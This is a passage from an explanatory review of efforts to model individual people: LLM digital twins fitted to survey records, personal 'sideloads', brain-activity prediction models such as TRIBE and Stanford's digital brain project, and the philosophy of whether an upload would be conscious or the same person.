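Because the Twin-2K-500 participants had answered some questions twice, the researchers could estimate the noise in their answers. Noise made up 38.8% of the variation in the deviations, and the other 61.2% was stable. Of the stable part, 6.4 percentage points came from a general tendency to give high or low answers. The other 54.8 points were specific to the person and the question, such as an unusual fondness for jazz or dislike of coriander. The twins recovered about a tenth of this specific part, while people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58%. The low correlations are therefore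 mostly due to the twins' errors rather than to people answering at random.

The little that the twins recover is specific to each person. In the data from Peng and colleagues, the twins' predictions accounted for at most 4.44% of the variation in people's deviations. When Ahn and colleagues matched each person with somebody else's predictions, the figure never exceeded 0.036% in 10,000 shuffles.

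It is less clear whether the records contain too little information or the language models use it poorly. Ahn and colleagues applied ridge regression, a standard statistical method, to the Twin-2K-500 records. It accounted for 15.4% of the variation in deviations, compared with 5.3% for the language model. But the regression was also fitted to other people's answers to the same questions, which the language model was not given. The twins did far better on ten questions about support for public policies than on the rest, which suggests that relevant records help. However, Peng and colleagues found lower correlations on political outcomes than on others, so relevant records aren't always enough.

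Fine-tuning made the problem worse in both cases Ahn and colleagues examined. In the Twin-2K-500 data, the question-specific part that the model recovered fell from 5.67 percentage points to 0.52. Park and colleagues did better, raising one model's survey accuracy from 69.0% to 75.2% by fine-tuning. But they trained it on other participants' answers to the same questions as in the test, so the method is no use for a question nobody has asked before.

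Kinzinger and Hartmann obtained much better results from the German panel. Their best accuracy was 78.8%, and their best correlation across people was 0.590, three times that of Peng and colleagues. The held-out questions came from the same survey as the record, so the record probably contained similar questions for many of them, whereas Peng and colleagues wrote new studies. Asking the model to reason before answering improved the correlation but left accuracy unchanged, another sign that the two scores measure different abilities.

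*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed 12 behavioural experiments with the Twin-2K-500 participants and their digital twins. The twins could reproduce the average effect of an experiment but gave little information about which people differed from the average. Researchers who want to replace some of their human participants with twins need that information, because without it the twins' answers barely reduce the uncertainty in the result. Newer models and richer records did not reliably help.

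### Imitating one person in depth

Some people put far more work into a model of one individual than any of these studies did. Alexey Turchin, who writes about technological routes to immortality, calls the result a sideload, after an idea in Greg Egan's novel *Zendegi*. The builder writes a very large file about a living person and keeps correcting it with that person's help. Turchin tried the procedure on himself in 2024:

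1. List the 100 to 500 facts that best predict everyday behaviour, such as age, native language and habits, and put the most predictive first. These always go in the prompt.
2. Put diaries and minor memories in a separate file for retrieval. The name of a literature teacher should come up only if somebody asks for it.
3. Add chat logs as examples of the person's style.
4. Begin the prompt with about 30 general rules, which would work for anyone. They tell the model how to use the facts and have it write the person's thoughts, actions and surroundings as well as speech.
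5. Question the model and correct it. If it gets a fact wrong, add facts. If the tone is wrong, add a rule or an example. Then repeat.

Turchin's main file had about 300,000 tokens (a token is a few characters of text), and the memory file, mostly 15 years of diaries, had another 800,000. After about a month's work, Turchin judged the sideload to be 70% right on facts and 20% right on what he called "vibe", with almost no ability to produce original insights. These scores are much weaker evidence than the survey results, because Turchin was the only grader and had already written answers to the kinds of question he expected to ask. He also estimated that the files held only about a tenth of the memories he could have put into words.

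In early 2026 an acquaintance of Igor Kiriluk, a Russian scientist and transhumanist, built a more elaborate model. Kiriluk had died suddenly in 2022 and could not correct it. The builder collected 2,000 pages of Kiriluk's private messages, 1,300 pages of his scientific writing, and his mother's recollections and recordings, about 4,000 pages or 3 million tokens in all. The working file contains AI-written summaries of 889 chats. At 4.2 megabytes, it is probably closer to one million tokens, so some detail must have been lost before the model could use it.

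The system produces each reply in about 25 steps. Some load the file and notes on earlier conversations, and others choose a mood, a bodily sensation or a place in the virtual garden where the simulated Kiriluk lives. One language model then plans the reply, a second writes it, and the first edits it. The builder found that, when used alone, one model wrote too neatly and the other drifted out of character. Running the system costs a little over $100 a month, and a person has to correct errors every day.

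A close friend of Kiriluk's thought that the simulation captured his style, slang and interests very accurately. But a close friend is not a neutral judge, and the builder reported no blind test against messages kept out of the file. Much of the simulated inner life also comes from scheduling software, which picks bodily sensations by weighted chance and, after mentioning diabetes, does not mention it again for 25 messages. These rules make the conversation less repetitive, but they do not show what Kiriluk felt.

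### Filming a thousand people

Text leaves out most of what people do. One proposal would have 1,000 volunteers wear cameras during all their waking hours for five years. Engineers would then train a model to predict each person's next action from everything the camera had recorded so far, a technique called behaviour cloning. At 14 hours a day, the total would be:

1,000 × 14 × 365 × 5 ≈ 25.6 million hours ≈ 2,900 years of video

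That is about 15 times as much video as Stable Video Diffusion, an open video model, was trained on. The proposal puts the cost of the recordings at under $2 million, or less than $2,000 per volunteer. That budget would cover storage. If an hour of compressed video took one gigabyte, disks would cost about $280,000 at the $11 per terabyte used earlier for brain scans. The budget would not cover wages, because it comes to eight cents per hour of recording. Training the model would cost extra.

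The recordings would show what people actually do, which might help where interviews fail, as in the economic games. They would not show what people think. The proposal concedes that a model trained on outward behaviour could go wrong in unfamiliar situations, but argues that so much video would force it to work in roughly the way a person does. That is optimistic, given that Sandberg and Bostrom doubt even a lifelong recording could determine a brain's synapses. Turchin adds that many events that shaped a person happened years before the recording began, or only in the person's head.

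Behaviour cloning would also need a tougher test than raw accuracy. People repeat themselves, so a program that predicted the same breakfast and route to work as yesterday would often be right. A convincing test would concentrate on unusual days and measure whether the model predicts the person's behaviour better than a simple record of their habits does.

### Characteristic failures

Models of people produce false memories. Turchin's sideload, for example, produced the false claim that he had worried about the dangers of AI since the 1990s. Small errors can also break the illusion. HealthDay's *AI Can Create 'Ghosts' Of Lost Loved Ones* (2026) describes a study in which 16 bereaved people talked to simulations of someone they had lost. One man nearly ended the session because his simulated stepfather called him "champ", a word his real stepfather would never have used. All 16 still said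 they would try it again, so the approval of friends and relatives is not good evidence that a model is accurate.

When the record doesn't settle a question, a model tends to fall back on stereotypes. In the experiments by Peng and colleagues, the answers of twins with full records were much closer to those of twins with only demographic facts than to those of the real people. Turchin's sideload was coarser and more aggressive than he is, apparently because the model associated those traits with men of his age and nationality. Better records and models can reduce the problem. The latest twins from Park and colleagues agreed with the person slightly more often than they agreed with a demographic prediction.

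Twins' answers also vary too little. Peng and colleagues found that they were less spread out than people's on 154 of 164 outcomes, and Di Cursi and colleagues found that models often missed people with very high or very low personality scores. Greater variety does not by itself make twins more accurate. Fine-tuning raised the typical spread of answers in Peng and colleagues' data from 63% of the human spread to 93%, but each twin's answers then matched those of its own person less closely.

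Part of the sameness comes from twins being too knowledgeable and too sensible. Toubia and colleagues asked people and their twins how many African countries belong to the United Nations, after showing them a misleading number. The number swayed people's answers, but 98.8% of the twins answered correctly. In another question, a vaccine with a 5% risk of death protected against a flu with a 10% risk. About 45% of people refused the vaccine, compared with 4% of twins.

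Finally, these models do not learn as a person does. Conversations do not change the underlying language model, so new information has to be stored in notes that the model reads next time. When an early version of the Kiriluk model was told that one of his articles had already been published, the correction lasted only for that conversation, and in a later one the model's replies treated the article as something he ought to finish. The builder added a file of corrected facts that the system updates after every conversation and reads before anything else. The model still often forgets things and keeps returning to his unfinished doctorate. Most of the survey studies compared twins with answers that people gave within weeks or months of the original record, so they provide little evidence of how quickly a twin becomes outdated as the person changes.

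## Modelling an individual brain from recordings of its activity

Researchers can also record a living brain's activity and train a neural network to predict it. The recordings contain much that a person never says or writes, and making them does not require the person to die. The result is still a simulation, because the network does not copy the brain's wiring.

### What each instrument can record

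Most of the coverage figures in this table come from Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Instrument | What it measures | Detail in space | Detail in time | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | Electric fields at the scalp | Centimetres | Milliseconds | Much of the brain, but no single neurons |
| MEG | Magnetic fields outside the head | Usually somewhat finer than EEG | Milliseconds | Much of the brain, but no single neurons |
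| Functional MRI | Blood oxygen | About a millimetre | Seconds | Whole brain, with tens of thousands of neurons per voxel |
| Implanted electrodes | Voltage next to neurons | Single neurons | Single spikes | Several thousand neurons at most, usually hundreds in people |
| Calcium imaging | Light from a protein that glows when a neuron is active | Single neurons | Often 1–30 images a second | About 1 million neurons in a mouse, or 80% of a fish larva's brain |
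| Voltage imaging | Light that changes with a neuron's voltage | Single neurons | Single spikes | Tens of thousands of neurons |

A million neurons is only 1.4% of a mouse's brain. Nobody has yet recorded single spikes from more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once, because recording a larger share of them usually reduces the recording's speed, length or signal quality.

In some of the largest mouse experiments, reported in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) mostly imaged a patch of cortex about 1.2 by 1.1 millimetres at four depths. Their laser scanned the cells in turn and measured each one only 6.3 times a second, and a neuron can fire several times between measurements. Scanning more tissue would have made the measurements of each cell even less frequent.

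Depth is a second obstacle. Brain tissue scatters light, so the researchers doubled the laser's power about every 150 micrometres as they focused deeper, reaching the maximum of 100 milliwatts at about 420 micrometres. By the same rule, imaging at one millimetre would take about 1.4 watts, enough to risk heating the tissue, and a mouse's brain is several millimetres deep. The recordings also missed inhibitory neurons, because only excitatory ones made the glowing protein. Zebrafish larvae come closest to full coverage because they are tiny and transparent.

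### A predictive model of the mouse visual cortex

Wang and colleagues recorded about 135,000 neurons in 14 mice as the animals watched videos. Each mouse's head was fixed in place, but it could walk on a treadmill. The researchers then trained a network with four parts:

1. The first part uses the position of the eye to work out how the screen looked to the mouse.
2. The second tracks the mouse's running and the size of its pupil, which indicate how alert it is.
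3. The third and largest, called the core, turns the video into a set of visual features.
4. The last gives each neuron a location in the visual field and 512 weights, which set how strongly the neuron responds to each feature there.

They trained the core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice, covering about 66,000 neurons. To model a new mouse, they kept the core fixed and fitted only the other three parts, using 4 to 76 minutes of that animal's responses to video. This is why they call it a foundation model, a term for a large network that others can adapt to new tasks with little extra data.

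A neuron's response to the same stimulus varies, so the researchers scored each model by dividing the correlation between predicted and recorded activity by the highest correlation a perfect model could achieve. With the shared core, the typical neuron's score passed 0.65 in every new mouse after less than 30 minutes of training data, while models trained from scratch on one mouse needed over an hour. A score of 0.65 means the model accounts for about 42% (0.65 squared) of the predictable variation.

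The adapted models also predicted responses to kinds of image absent from their training, including still photographs, flashing dots and moving noise. Sixteen minutes of ordinary video was enough for a score above 0.55 on drifting striped patches. The models also reproduced a standard laboratory measurement, the angle of line that a neuron prefers, with a typical error of 4 degrees for the most selective 11% of neurons. These results are much better evidence for the models than a good score on more of the same videos, and they make the models useful for planning experiments, including ones that use images to activate chosen neurons.

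Wang and colleagues then fitted the model to the mouse from the MICrONS project. They used each neuron's 512 weights to predict which of four visual areas it was in, and were right 68% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When they predicted which of 11 types, defined by shape, the neuron was, they were right 32% of the time, compared with 9% for guessing. In related studies, the weights also helped predict which neurons were connected, even after accounting for how close together the neurons were.

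Structure and function are therefore related, but 32% is far too low for an emulation to rely on. Emulating a preserved brain would also require the opposite inference, from anatomy to activity.

The model covers one part of the brain in an animal that watches a screen without having to make decisions. Removing the information about running and pupil size reduced its accuracy by only 2.8%, but the loss might be larger for a mouse looking for food. Stanford's *The Enigma Project* is training larger networks, of about 1 billion parameters, on neural activity, vision and behaviour together.

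Thomas Serre of Brown University told The Brown Daily Herald (2026) that a model can make accurate predictions without its mechanisms matching those in the brain. In *How ‘Neural’ is a Neural Foundation Model?*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) examined the internal units of a leading model much as a physiologist would examine neurons. They found that its successive stages represented images in quite different ways, though only the final output has to match the recordings.

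### Predicting human responses to film and speech

The best-known human models are Meta's TRIBE series, which predict functional MRI scans. *TRIBE* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2025) used scans of four people watching six seasons of *Friends* and four films. Three existing AI models process the pictures, the soundtrack and the transcript. Another network combines these models' internal activity to predict the signal in 1,000 brain regions.

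TRIBE won a 2025 competition with 263 teams. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.32 with people's brain responses to an unseen season of *Friends*, but only 0.21 for unfamiliar films and 0.17 for a silent Charlie Chaplin film.

These numbers look low partly because MRI scans are noisy. Participants watched two of the films twice, so the researchers could estimate the highest correlation a perfect model could reach:

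ceiling = √(2 ÷ (1 + 1/r))

Here *r* is the correlation between the recordings from a person's first and second viewings. If *r* were 0.20, the ceiling would be √(2 ÷ 6) = 0.58, and a model with a correlation of 0.31 would reach 0.31 ÷ 0.58 = 0.54 of the ceiling. TRIBE's actual average was 0.54, and it came close to the ceiling in regions that process sound and language.

d'Ascoli and colleagues describe this as 54% of the explainable variance, which is a mistake, because they did not square the correlation. The right figure is about 30%. For unfamiliar films it would be only about 14%, if their ceiling is also near 0.58.

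Its successor, TRIBE v2, uses far more data. In *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026) trained it on 452 hours of scans from 25 people and tested it on 695 others. It predicts activity at 20,484 points on the brain's surface and in 8,802 voxels deeper down. When the researchers simulated classic experiments, such as flashing pictures of faces and places, the model's strongest responses were in the same regions as in the real experiments.

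TRIBE v2 is limited by the slowness of functional MRI, and it doesn't model touch, smell or balance. It also models the brain only as a passive observer, so it predicts activity in a viewer's visual cortex during a film but not the viewer's actions, such as walking out.

### How much of the prediction is individual

TRIBE v2, which Meta advertised as a "digital twin of human neural activity" in *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026), is not a model of any particular person's brain. Its predictions for new viewers, made without any data from them, matched the group's average response better than most of the viewers' own scans did. In the dataset with the clearest scans, its correlation with the average was nearly 0.4, about twice that of the median viewer. Averaging removes both noise and individual differences, so this result shows that the model is good at predicting what people's brains have in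 common.

The researchers could adapt the model to a person with at most an hour of scans. This improved its predictions in every dataset and made them two to four times as accurate as those of a simpler model trained on that person alone. But the adapted model had also learned from 25 other people, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of personal data. Other people's scans evidently helped to predict a person's own in the first version of TRIBE, where training on all four viewers together gave a correlation of 0.31, against 0.29 for separate training.

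Work on ferrets also suggests that individual brains have much in common. Parida, Wingert and colleagues (2026), in *A low-dimensional, generalizable encoding manifold for auditory cortex*, modelled more than 3,000 ferret neurons that respond to sound. A small set of common patterns accounted for over 80% of the variation in the model's activity across animals.

Researchers fitted simulations of 90 connected brain regions to resting scans of 6,986 people, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Digital brain twins link aging and dementia with environmental conditions*. They compared personal models with group models for 2,018 of these people, and the personal models fitted the scans 12% better on average. Only 19 people's models showed no improvement. The personal differences are therefore real but modest, at least at this resolution. Fitting an existing scan better is also weaker evidence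 than correctly predicting a new one.

Testing each person's model on other people's scans would measure more directly how much of its accuracy is specific to that person. If Ann's model predicted her new scans with a correlation of 0.30, and Ben's model predicted the same scans with a correlation of 0.28, nearly all of her model's accuracy would come from what she and Ben share. Anyone who calls a model a digital twin of a person should report this comparison.

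### Stanford's digital brain

Several groups, including Meta, Stanford and Neuralink, are betting tens of millions of dollars that predictive models will keep improving with more brain data, according to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026). Bing Brunton, whose group built the digital sphinx, and Patrick Mineault debated in *The Journal of Neuroscience* whether such models will explain the brain, and whether explaining it would also require modelling the body.

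Stanford announced one of the largest of these efforts on 2 November 2026. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the team plans to collect about 14,000 hours of recordings from roughly 100 people over five years. Private donors are funding the project, and Stanford has not disclosed the amount.

*University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* (Chan, 2026) describes plans to record participants' brain activity with functional MRI, to show where it occurs, and in separate sessions with MEG, to show when. In the first of ten sets of experiments, participants will watch scenes, direct their attention, make memory judgements and describe what they experienced. Nine days after the project's launch, the team was still waiting for ethics approval to recruit anyone.

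The Transmitter notes doubts about both the project's feasibility and its scientific use. The boldest part of the plan is what Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) calls the super-resolution hypothesis, which holds that a model fitted to MRI, MEG and behaviour at once will become more detailed than any of these sources and will rival recordings from implanted electrodes. Combining the data should rule out some models that would fit one instrument alone. But tens of thousands of neurons contribute to each MRI voxel, and many different patterns of firing would produce the same MRI and MEG signals. The team could test the hypothesis in patients who already have electrodes for medical reasons, by checking whether the model predicts the activity of individual neurons it was never fitted to.

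The amount of data may also matter less than the total suggests. TRIBE v2's accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount with each doubling of the hours of scans per person, with no sign of levelling off. Stanford's plan works out at 140 hours per person, which is only about one doubling from the 67 or so for the *Friends* viewers. Having 100 people and a second instrument should also help, though mostly with modelling what brains have in common.

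Stanford's researchers also want to predict the effects of disturbing the brain, which could show, for example, where to stimulate it to move a patient from a diseased state to a healthy one. Recordings of people watching scenes are a poor basis for such predictions without experiments that stimulate real brains.

### What a twin of one brain would need

Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick led a 2026 review of digital brain twins in *Nature Reviews Electrical Engineering*. According to the University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy*, the review defines a twin as a model built from one person's brain data and updated as new measurements arrive. A single model trained on 100 volunteers meets this definition only if someone adapts it to one of them and keeps it up to date.

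Zhang and colleagues consider measurement a bigger obstacle than computing power. They propose grading models by how much biological data constrains them, instead of by how many neurons they simulate. According to *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem* (The Brighter Side of News), Zhang's group expects digital twins of human brains to combine detailed electron microscope maps of small samples, statistical estimates of cell types and wiring across larger areas, and MRI scans of the individual.

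This is a sensible way to study disease, but only the MRI scans would come from the living person, and the fine wiring would be typical of humans in general. If memories depend on which synapses are strong, a hybrid twin with plausible synapses would still have either someone else's memories or no memories.

### Lo-fi emulation

Some people hope that coarse brain data will be enough if combined with a very detailed record of behaviour. Catalin Mitelut's *Lo-fi Approaches for Uploading* presents this "lo-fi" emulation as a possibly quicker route to uploading than recording every neuron. Researchers would record an animal's natural behaviour for weeks, and a limited sample of its neural activity, then train a model on both. Mitelut began collecting multi-week recordings of rodents for this purpose at New York University, and proposes a "Turing test for agency" to judge whether a model reproduces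 natural behaviour accurately enough.

The proposal depends on whether the neural data adds anything. A good score on a behavioural test would not settle that, because a model trained on behaviour alone might do just as well. An experiment could separate the two by training four versions of the same network for each person:

| Version | Training data |
|---|---|
| A | The person's behaviour |
| B | The same behaviour and the person's own brain recordings |
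| C | The same behaviour and another person's brain recordings from the same tasks |
| D | As much extra behaviour as the cost of the brain recordings would buy |

All four would then predict what the person does in later weeks, including in unfamiliar situations, without new brain recordings. If B did better than A, that would show that brain data helped. B would also have to beat C to show that the benefit came from data on this person's brain and not from learning about brains in general. Beating D would show that the scanner was worth its cost. The experiment would be easiest in rodents, where researchers can record single neurons for weeks.

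Brain data seems most likely to help where different processes lead to the same action. Two people may both refuse a bet, one from fear and the other after working out the odds, but act differently when the stakes change. A brain scan might reveal the difference before then. Where people have already shown the relevant habit many times, money is probably better spent on recording more of their behaviour than on scanning their brains.

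Existing studies come close to this experiment but do not answer its question. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI describes personalised networks for 45 children aged 7 to 9, 21 of whom had mathematical learning disabilities. The children solved addition and subtraction problems during functional MRI, and the researchers trained each child's network to give similar answers, including the wrong ones. Matching the answers does not show how much the scans would improve predictions of the child's next mistake.

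*A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay* (2026) reports that the overall strength of TRIBE's predicted brain response in each second of a video could not be used to find the parts that viewers replay. TRIBE calculates its predictions from the video itself, without measurements of the viewers' brains, so the result provides little evidence about what real recordings would add.

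## Deciding whether a model of a person is an upload

People who call a model an upload may mean that it behaves like a particular person, that it has a mind, or that it is that person. A model could meet one of these conditions without the others. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers imagines a twin who matches you molecule for molecule. The twin would behave as you do and be just as conscious, but if somebody killed you, the twin's survival would not save you. Conversely, someone with advanced dementia no longer behaves as they did, but their family still regards them as the same person.

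Researchers can test behaviour by comparing the model's answers and actions with the person's. No instrument detects consciousness, so to judge whether the model has a mind they have to rely on theories about which systems are conscious. Experiments help even less with identity, because an upload that was the original person and one that was only an excellent copy would both remember the same childhood and claim to be that person.

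### How much information a copy needs

A model can do well on behavioural tests without containing what the person's brain contained. Zanichelli and colleagues argue that a diary holds too little information to determine its writer's brain. They rely on a calculation by Anders Sandberg in *How many persons can there be* (2012). Sandberg asked how much information someone with unlimited computing power but no access to a person's brain would need to pick out that brain from all possible brains.

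The calculation starts with 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ synapses. The neurons form about 5 × 10²¹ pairs, and there are roughly 10 to the power of 7 × 10¹⁵ ways to distribute the synapses among them. Each factor of ten takes 3.32 bits to specify, so picking out one exact wiring takes about 23 petabits (a petabit is 10¹⁵ bits). But nobody becomes a different person when a few synapses change. Sandberg assumes that brains with 90% of their connections in common belong to the same person, which makes each person a group of about 10 to the power of 0.95 × 10¹⁵ brains. Picking out the right group takes:

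(7 × 10¹⁵ − 0.95 × 10¹⁵) × 3.32 ≈ 2 × 10¹⁶ bits = 20 petabits = 2.5 petabytes

An emulation would need somewhat more storage than this. Sandberg and Bostrom allow eight bytes per synapse, or 8 petabytes.

People reveal information about themselves far too slowly to supply 20 petabits. Someone who twitched every muscle ten times a second would produce a few kilobits a second, and Sandberg puts ordinary email at about 41 bits a second. Even at 10 kilobits a second, producing 20 petabits would take 63,000 years. Doing it within 80 years would require about 8 megabits of new, relevant information every second, day and night.

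The next table compares several records with the 2.5 petabytes. At four bytes per token, the 3-million-token file is about as large as the material collected on Igor Kiriluk. The typing figure comes from *How Complex Are Individual Differences?*, an essay on whether people could be reconstructed from records.

| Record | Size | Fraction of 2.5 petabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Five personality traits, each measured to 1% | 33 bits | 1 in 600 trillion |
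| File of 3 million tokens | 12 megabytes | 1 in 200 million |
| Typing 100 words a minute for a whole waking life | 22 gigabytes | 1 in 110,000 |
| Everything the senses send to the brain in 80 years | 63 petabytes | 25 times as much |

The 12 megabytes overstate how much information the file holds, because text is repetitive. At about one bit of new information per character, it holds only 1.5 megabytes, less than a billionth of the total.

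The recording in the last row, of everything a person saw and heard, is large enough but doesn't show what their brain did with that input. Two programs can receive the same input and store different things, and babies differ in temperament before they have experienced much. Identifying a person also requires knowing very little about them. The 33 bits in the top row are enough to pick out one person from the 8 billion now alive, but they reveal almost nothing about that person's memories.

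### Whether most of a brain is shared

An obvious weakness of Sandberg's total is that nearly all the wirings it counts would produce a brain that could not see, speak or keep the body breathing. Real human brains are much more alike than these wirings, so a builder might start with a generic human brain and add only what distinguishes one person. *How Complex Are Individual Differences?* defends this approach and collects evidence that the part specific to each person is small.

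Its most important figure comes from the psychologist Thomas Landauer, who in 1986 used tests of reading and picture recognition to estimate that a person's memory has a net gain of about 1.4 billion bits, or 175 megabytes, over 70 years. Genes add little to this. Sandberg estimates that a person's genome differs from a standard human genome by about 20 megabytes, and a laboratory can read the genome from a flake of skin. In twin studies, genes account for about half of the variation in measured human traits.

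If these numbers captured everything individual about a person, the 12-megabyte file would hold about a fifteenth of the 1.4 billion bits in the memory part, or about 1% after compression. Collecting the rest would no longer be hopeless. At the essay's figure of 39 bits a second for ordinary speech, somebody could speak 1.4 billion bits in 10,000 hours, or five years of full-time talking without repetition. At Sandberg's figure of only a few bits a second, it would take more like 65 years.

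Landauer's estimate is based on what people could recall or recognise in a test, so it leaves out much of what makes people react differently to the same news. To turn a list of memories into an emulation, a builder would also need a complete map of a generic human brain and knowledge of how such a brain stores each memory, and nobody has either.

A more basic problem is that the records may not contain all of the individual part, however small it is. Suppose that two women leave identical diaries, emails and videos. One once saw a neighbour burn a letter and never told anyone, while the other saw nothing. A builder who works only from the records must produce the same model for both, and it will be wrong about at least one of them. More computing power would not help. With 100 independent yes-or-no memories of this kind, the chance of guessing them all correctly is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰.

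The essay replies that a memory someone can't easily recall is probably not crucial to who they are, and that forgotten events leave effects. If childhood abuse made someone unable to form relationships, the record will show the lack of relationships. This is reasonable for forgotten events, but it doesn't cover what the person remembers well and has never mentioned.

Digital twins offer a rough test of the generic-brain idea, because a language model already contains much of what people have in common and the personal file supplies the rest. So far, twins have recovered only about a tenth of what is stable and specific in people's survey answers, though longer records and better models may improve this. In a stricter test, a person would write down and seal several hundred private facts, and the builder would receive everything else. The model would have to guess the sealed facts better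 than a model of somebody similar. Neuroscientists could run a version on mice by predicting one mouse's wiring from a record of its behaviour and another mouse's connectome. The connections changed by learning, which an upload needs most, would probably be the hardest to predict.

The petabyte figure is therefore probably much too high an estimate of the information that makes someone an individual. But the missing information exists only in the person's brain, so a builder who wants it has to preserve and scan the brain.

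### Whether the model would have a mind

Functionalists hold that a system is conscious because of how its parts affect one another, whatever their material. Chalmers defends this view with a thought experiment in which tiny machines replace a person's neurons one at a time. Each machine responds to every input exactly as the original neuron did, so the person behaves as before and still reports being conscious. The person's consciousness must vanish at some step, fade gradually or remain.

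If a person's consciousness vanished suddenly while their neurons were being replaced one by one with artificial parts that worked the same way, their entire experience would have depended on a single neuron, or on a small piece of one. Chalmers finds this extremely unlikely, and he finds gradual fading hardly more believable. Halfway through the replacement, the person might see only in black and white while sincerely describing a red sunset, though nothing had gone wrong with their reasoning. Chalmers concludes that consciousness would most likely remain throughout, and that a computer model organised in the same way would be conscious too.

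The argument depends on whether anyone could be so wrong about their own experience. Some people who go blind after damage to the visual cortex insist that they can see, so large errors are possible. But brain damage may also have affected those patients' judgement, whereas the person in the thought experiment has lost no abilities. The argument is fairly persuasive for a perfect replacement. It gives less support to any emulation researchers could build soon, because it requires each artificial part to match its neuron in everything that affects the rest of the brain, including slow chemical changes. Chalmers also assumes that a computer can reproduce what neurons do.

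Chalmers's argument gives no reason to think that a language model imitating a person is conscious, because no series of small replacements leads from the person's brain to the model. A functionalist might still consider the model conscious on other grounds, if it had the right kind of organisation. Its descriptions of feelings are weak evidence that it has them, since it learned from human descriptions and would produce its own whether or not it felt anything. The same doubt would apply to an emulation that engineers had compressed to run faster. If they replaced part of it with a shortcut that produced the same words, Chalmers's argument would no longer cover it.

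According to integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, whether an emulation is conscious depends on the hardware it runs on. The theory equates consciousness with Φ (phi), the degree to which a physical system's parts jointly constrain its past and future states, beyond what the parts do separately. In an ordinary processor, each transistor affects only a few others at a time, so Φ stays very low whatever program is running. On this theory, a perfect emulation on an ordinary computer would have almost no consciousness, but the same emulation might be conscious on chips whose parts affect one another as neurons do.

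The theory therefore conflicts with Chalmers's conclusion. It implies that if the machines passed each neuron's work by radio to an ordinary computer, the person's experience would disappear at some point while they went on describing it. Critics also object that the formula gives a high Φ to large, regular grids of simple logic gates that do nothing intelligent. Tononi accepts this, but many others take it as a reason to reject the theory.

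Biological theorists hold that only living systems can be conscious. They argue that a simulated brain would feel nothing, just as a simulated rainstorm makes nothing wet. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, for example, links consciousness to the processes by which a living body keeps itself alive. Chalmers replies that nobody knows how neurons produce experience either, and that nobody has found a difference in principle that would rule out conscious silicon systems. This challenge is fair but doesn't refute the biological view, because brains are still the only systems everyone agrees are conscious.

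| Theory | Detailed emulation, ordinary computer | Detailed emulation, brain-like chips | Language-model imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionalism | Conscious, if it keeps the organisation that matters | The same | Uncertain, and resembling the person doesn't settle it |
| Integrated information theory | Almost no consciousness | Possibly conscious | Almost no consciousness on an ordinary computer |
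| Biological views | Not conscious | Not conscious | Not conscious |

The emulation would behave the same way under all three theories, so watching it could not show which is right. Chalmers predicts that most people would stop doubting once they had friends with partly artificial brains who seemed normal. He is probably right, but what people came to believe would not show which theory is true.

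### Whether the model would be the same person

Even a conscious model might be a new person with someone else's memories. On the psychological view of identity, you survive as whoever continues your mental life. The philosopher Eric Olson explains that on this view an upload would be you, because its mental properties would resemble yours and yours would have caused them, much as the mental properties you had yesterday caused the ones you have today. On the bodily view, you survive only as long as your brain or living body does, so destroying your brain to scan it would kill you.

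Philosophers disagree about which view is right. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, reported by Chalmers, 34% favoured a psychological view and 17% a biological one. Asked about a teleporter that destroys the traveller and builds a duplicate from new matter, 38% thought the traveller would survive and 31% thought the traveller would die. In the 2020 survey, about 54% of respondents called uploading death and 27% called it survival.

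The body may also affect what a person is like. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an argument that an upload would need a close copy of the original body, because hormones influence mood and drives, and the brain adapts its motor skills to particular limbs. But people who lose limbs or receive new organs keep their memories and remain recognisably themselves. The brain evidently matters more than the rest of the body, though an upload with the wrong hormones might still seem changed.

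The psychological view is harder to defend when the original survives. Suppose a scanner copies Dave without harming him. Chalmers calls the original BioDave and the upload DigiDave. They can't both be strictly identical to Dave, because then they would be identical to each other, and one may be hungry while the other is not. If only BioDave is Dave, it is hard to see why destroying BioDave's brain would have turned DigiDave into Dave.

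Some philosophers accept that it would, because they think a person survives as whichever later being continues them most closely. On this view, your survival could depend on whether a machine in another room had worked. Derek Parfit gave a more radical answer in 1984. If surgeons put the two halves of your brain into two bodies, and both halves went on thinking as you did, you would not be identical to either person, but your memories, intentions and character would continue in both. Parfit concluded that this continuity, which he called Relation R, is what matters, rather than strict identity.

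In 2015, Michael Cerullo proposed instead that identity can branch, so that Dave continues as both men and neither has a better claim to be the original. His view gives somebody deciding whether to enter the scanner nearly the same advice as Parfit's, since both philosophers expect everything worth caring about to continue. Critics therefore doubt that branching identity improves on Parfit's account.

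*Branching Is Not a Bug; It’s a Feature* permits branching by distinguishing types from tokens. A novel is a type, and each printed copy is a token of it. Goldwater, in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that uploading is possible only if a mind is something abstract, like the novel. The leading theories of identity treat a mind as a particular thing, so they would have to change to allow uploading. That change seems hard to accept, because one of two uploads can be in pain while the other is comfortable, and a pattern they share can't be in pain at all.

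Bamford and Danaher (2017), in *Transfer of Personality to a Synthetic Human (‘Mind Uploading’)*, treat identity after uploading as something society constructs. Social agreement could settle who owns an uploaded person's house, but it would be less helpful to someone who wanted to know whether they would wake up after the scan.

### Gradual replacement and copying

Many people who would refuse to let anyone destroy their brain and build a copy would accept gradual replacement. Chalmers imagines replacing 1% of the brain of a man called Dave each month for 100 months. It seems absurd to say that any single month's operation would kill him, so he should still be Dave at the end. Chalmers considers this the safest way to upload, and is unsure whether anyone would survive destructive scanning.

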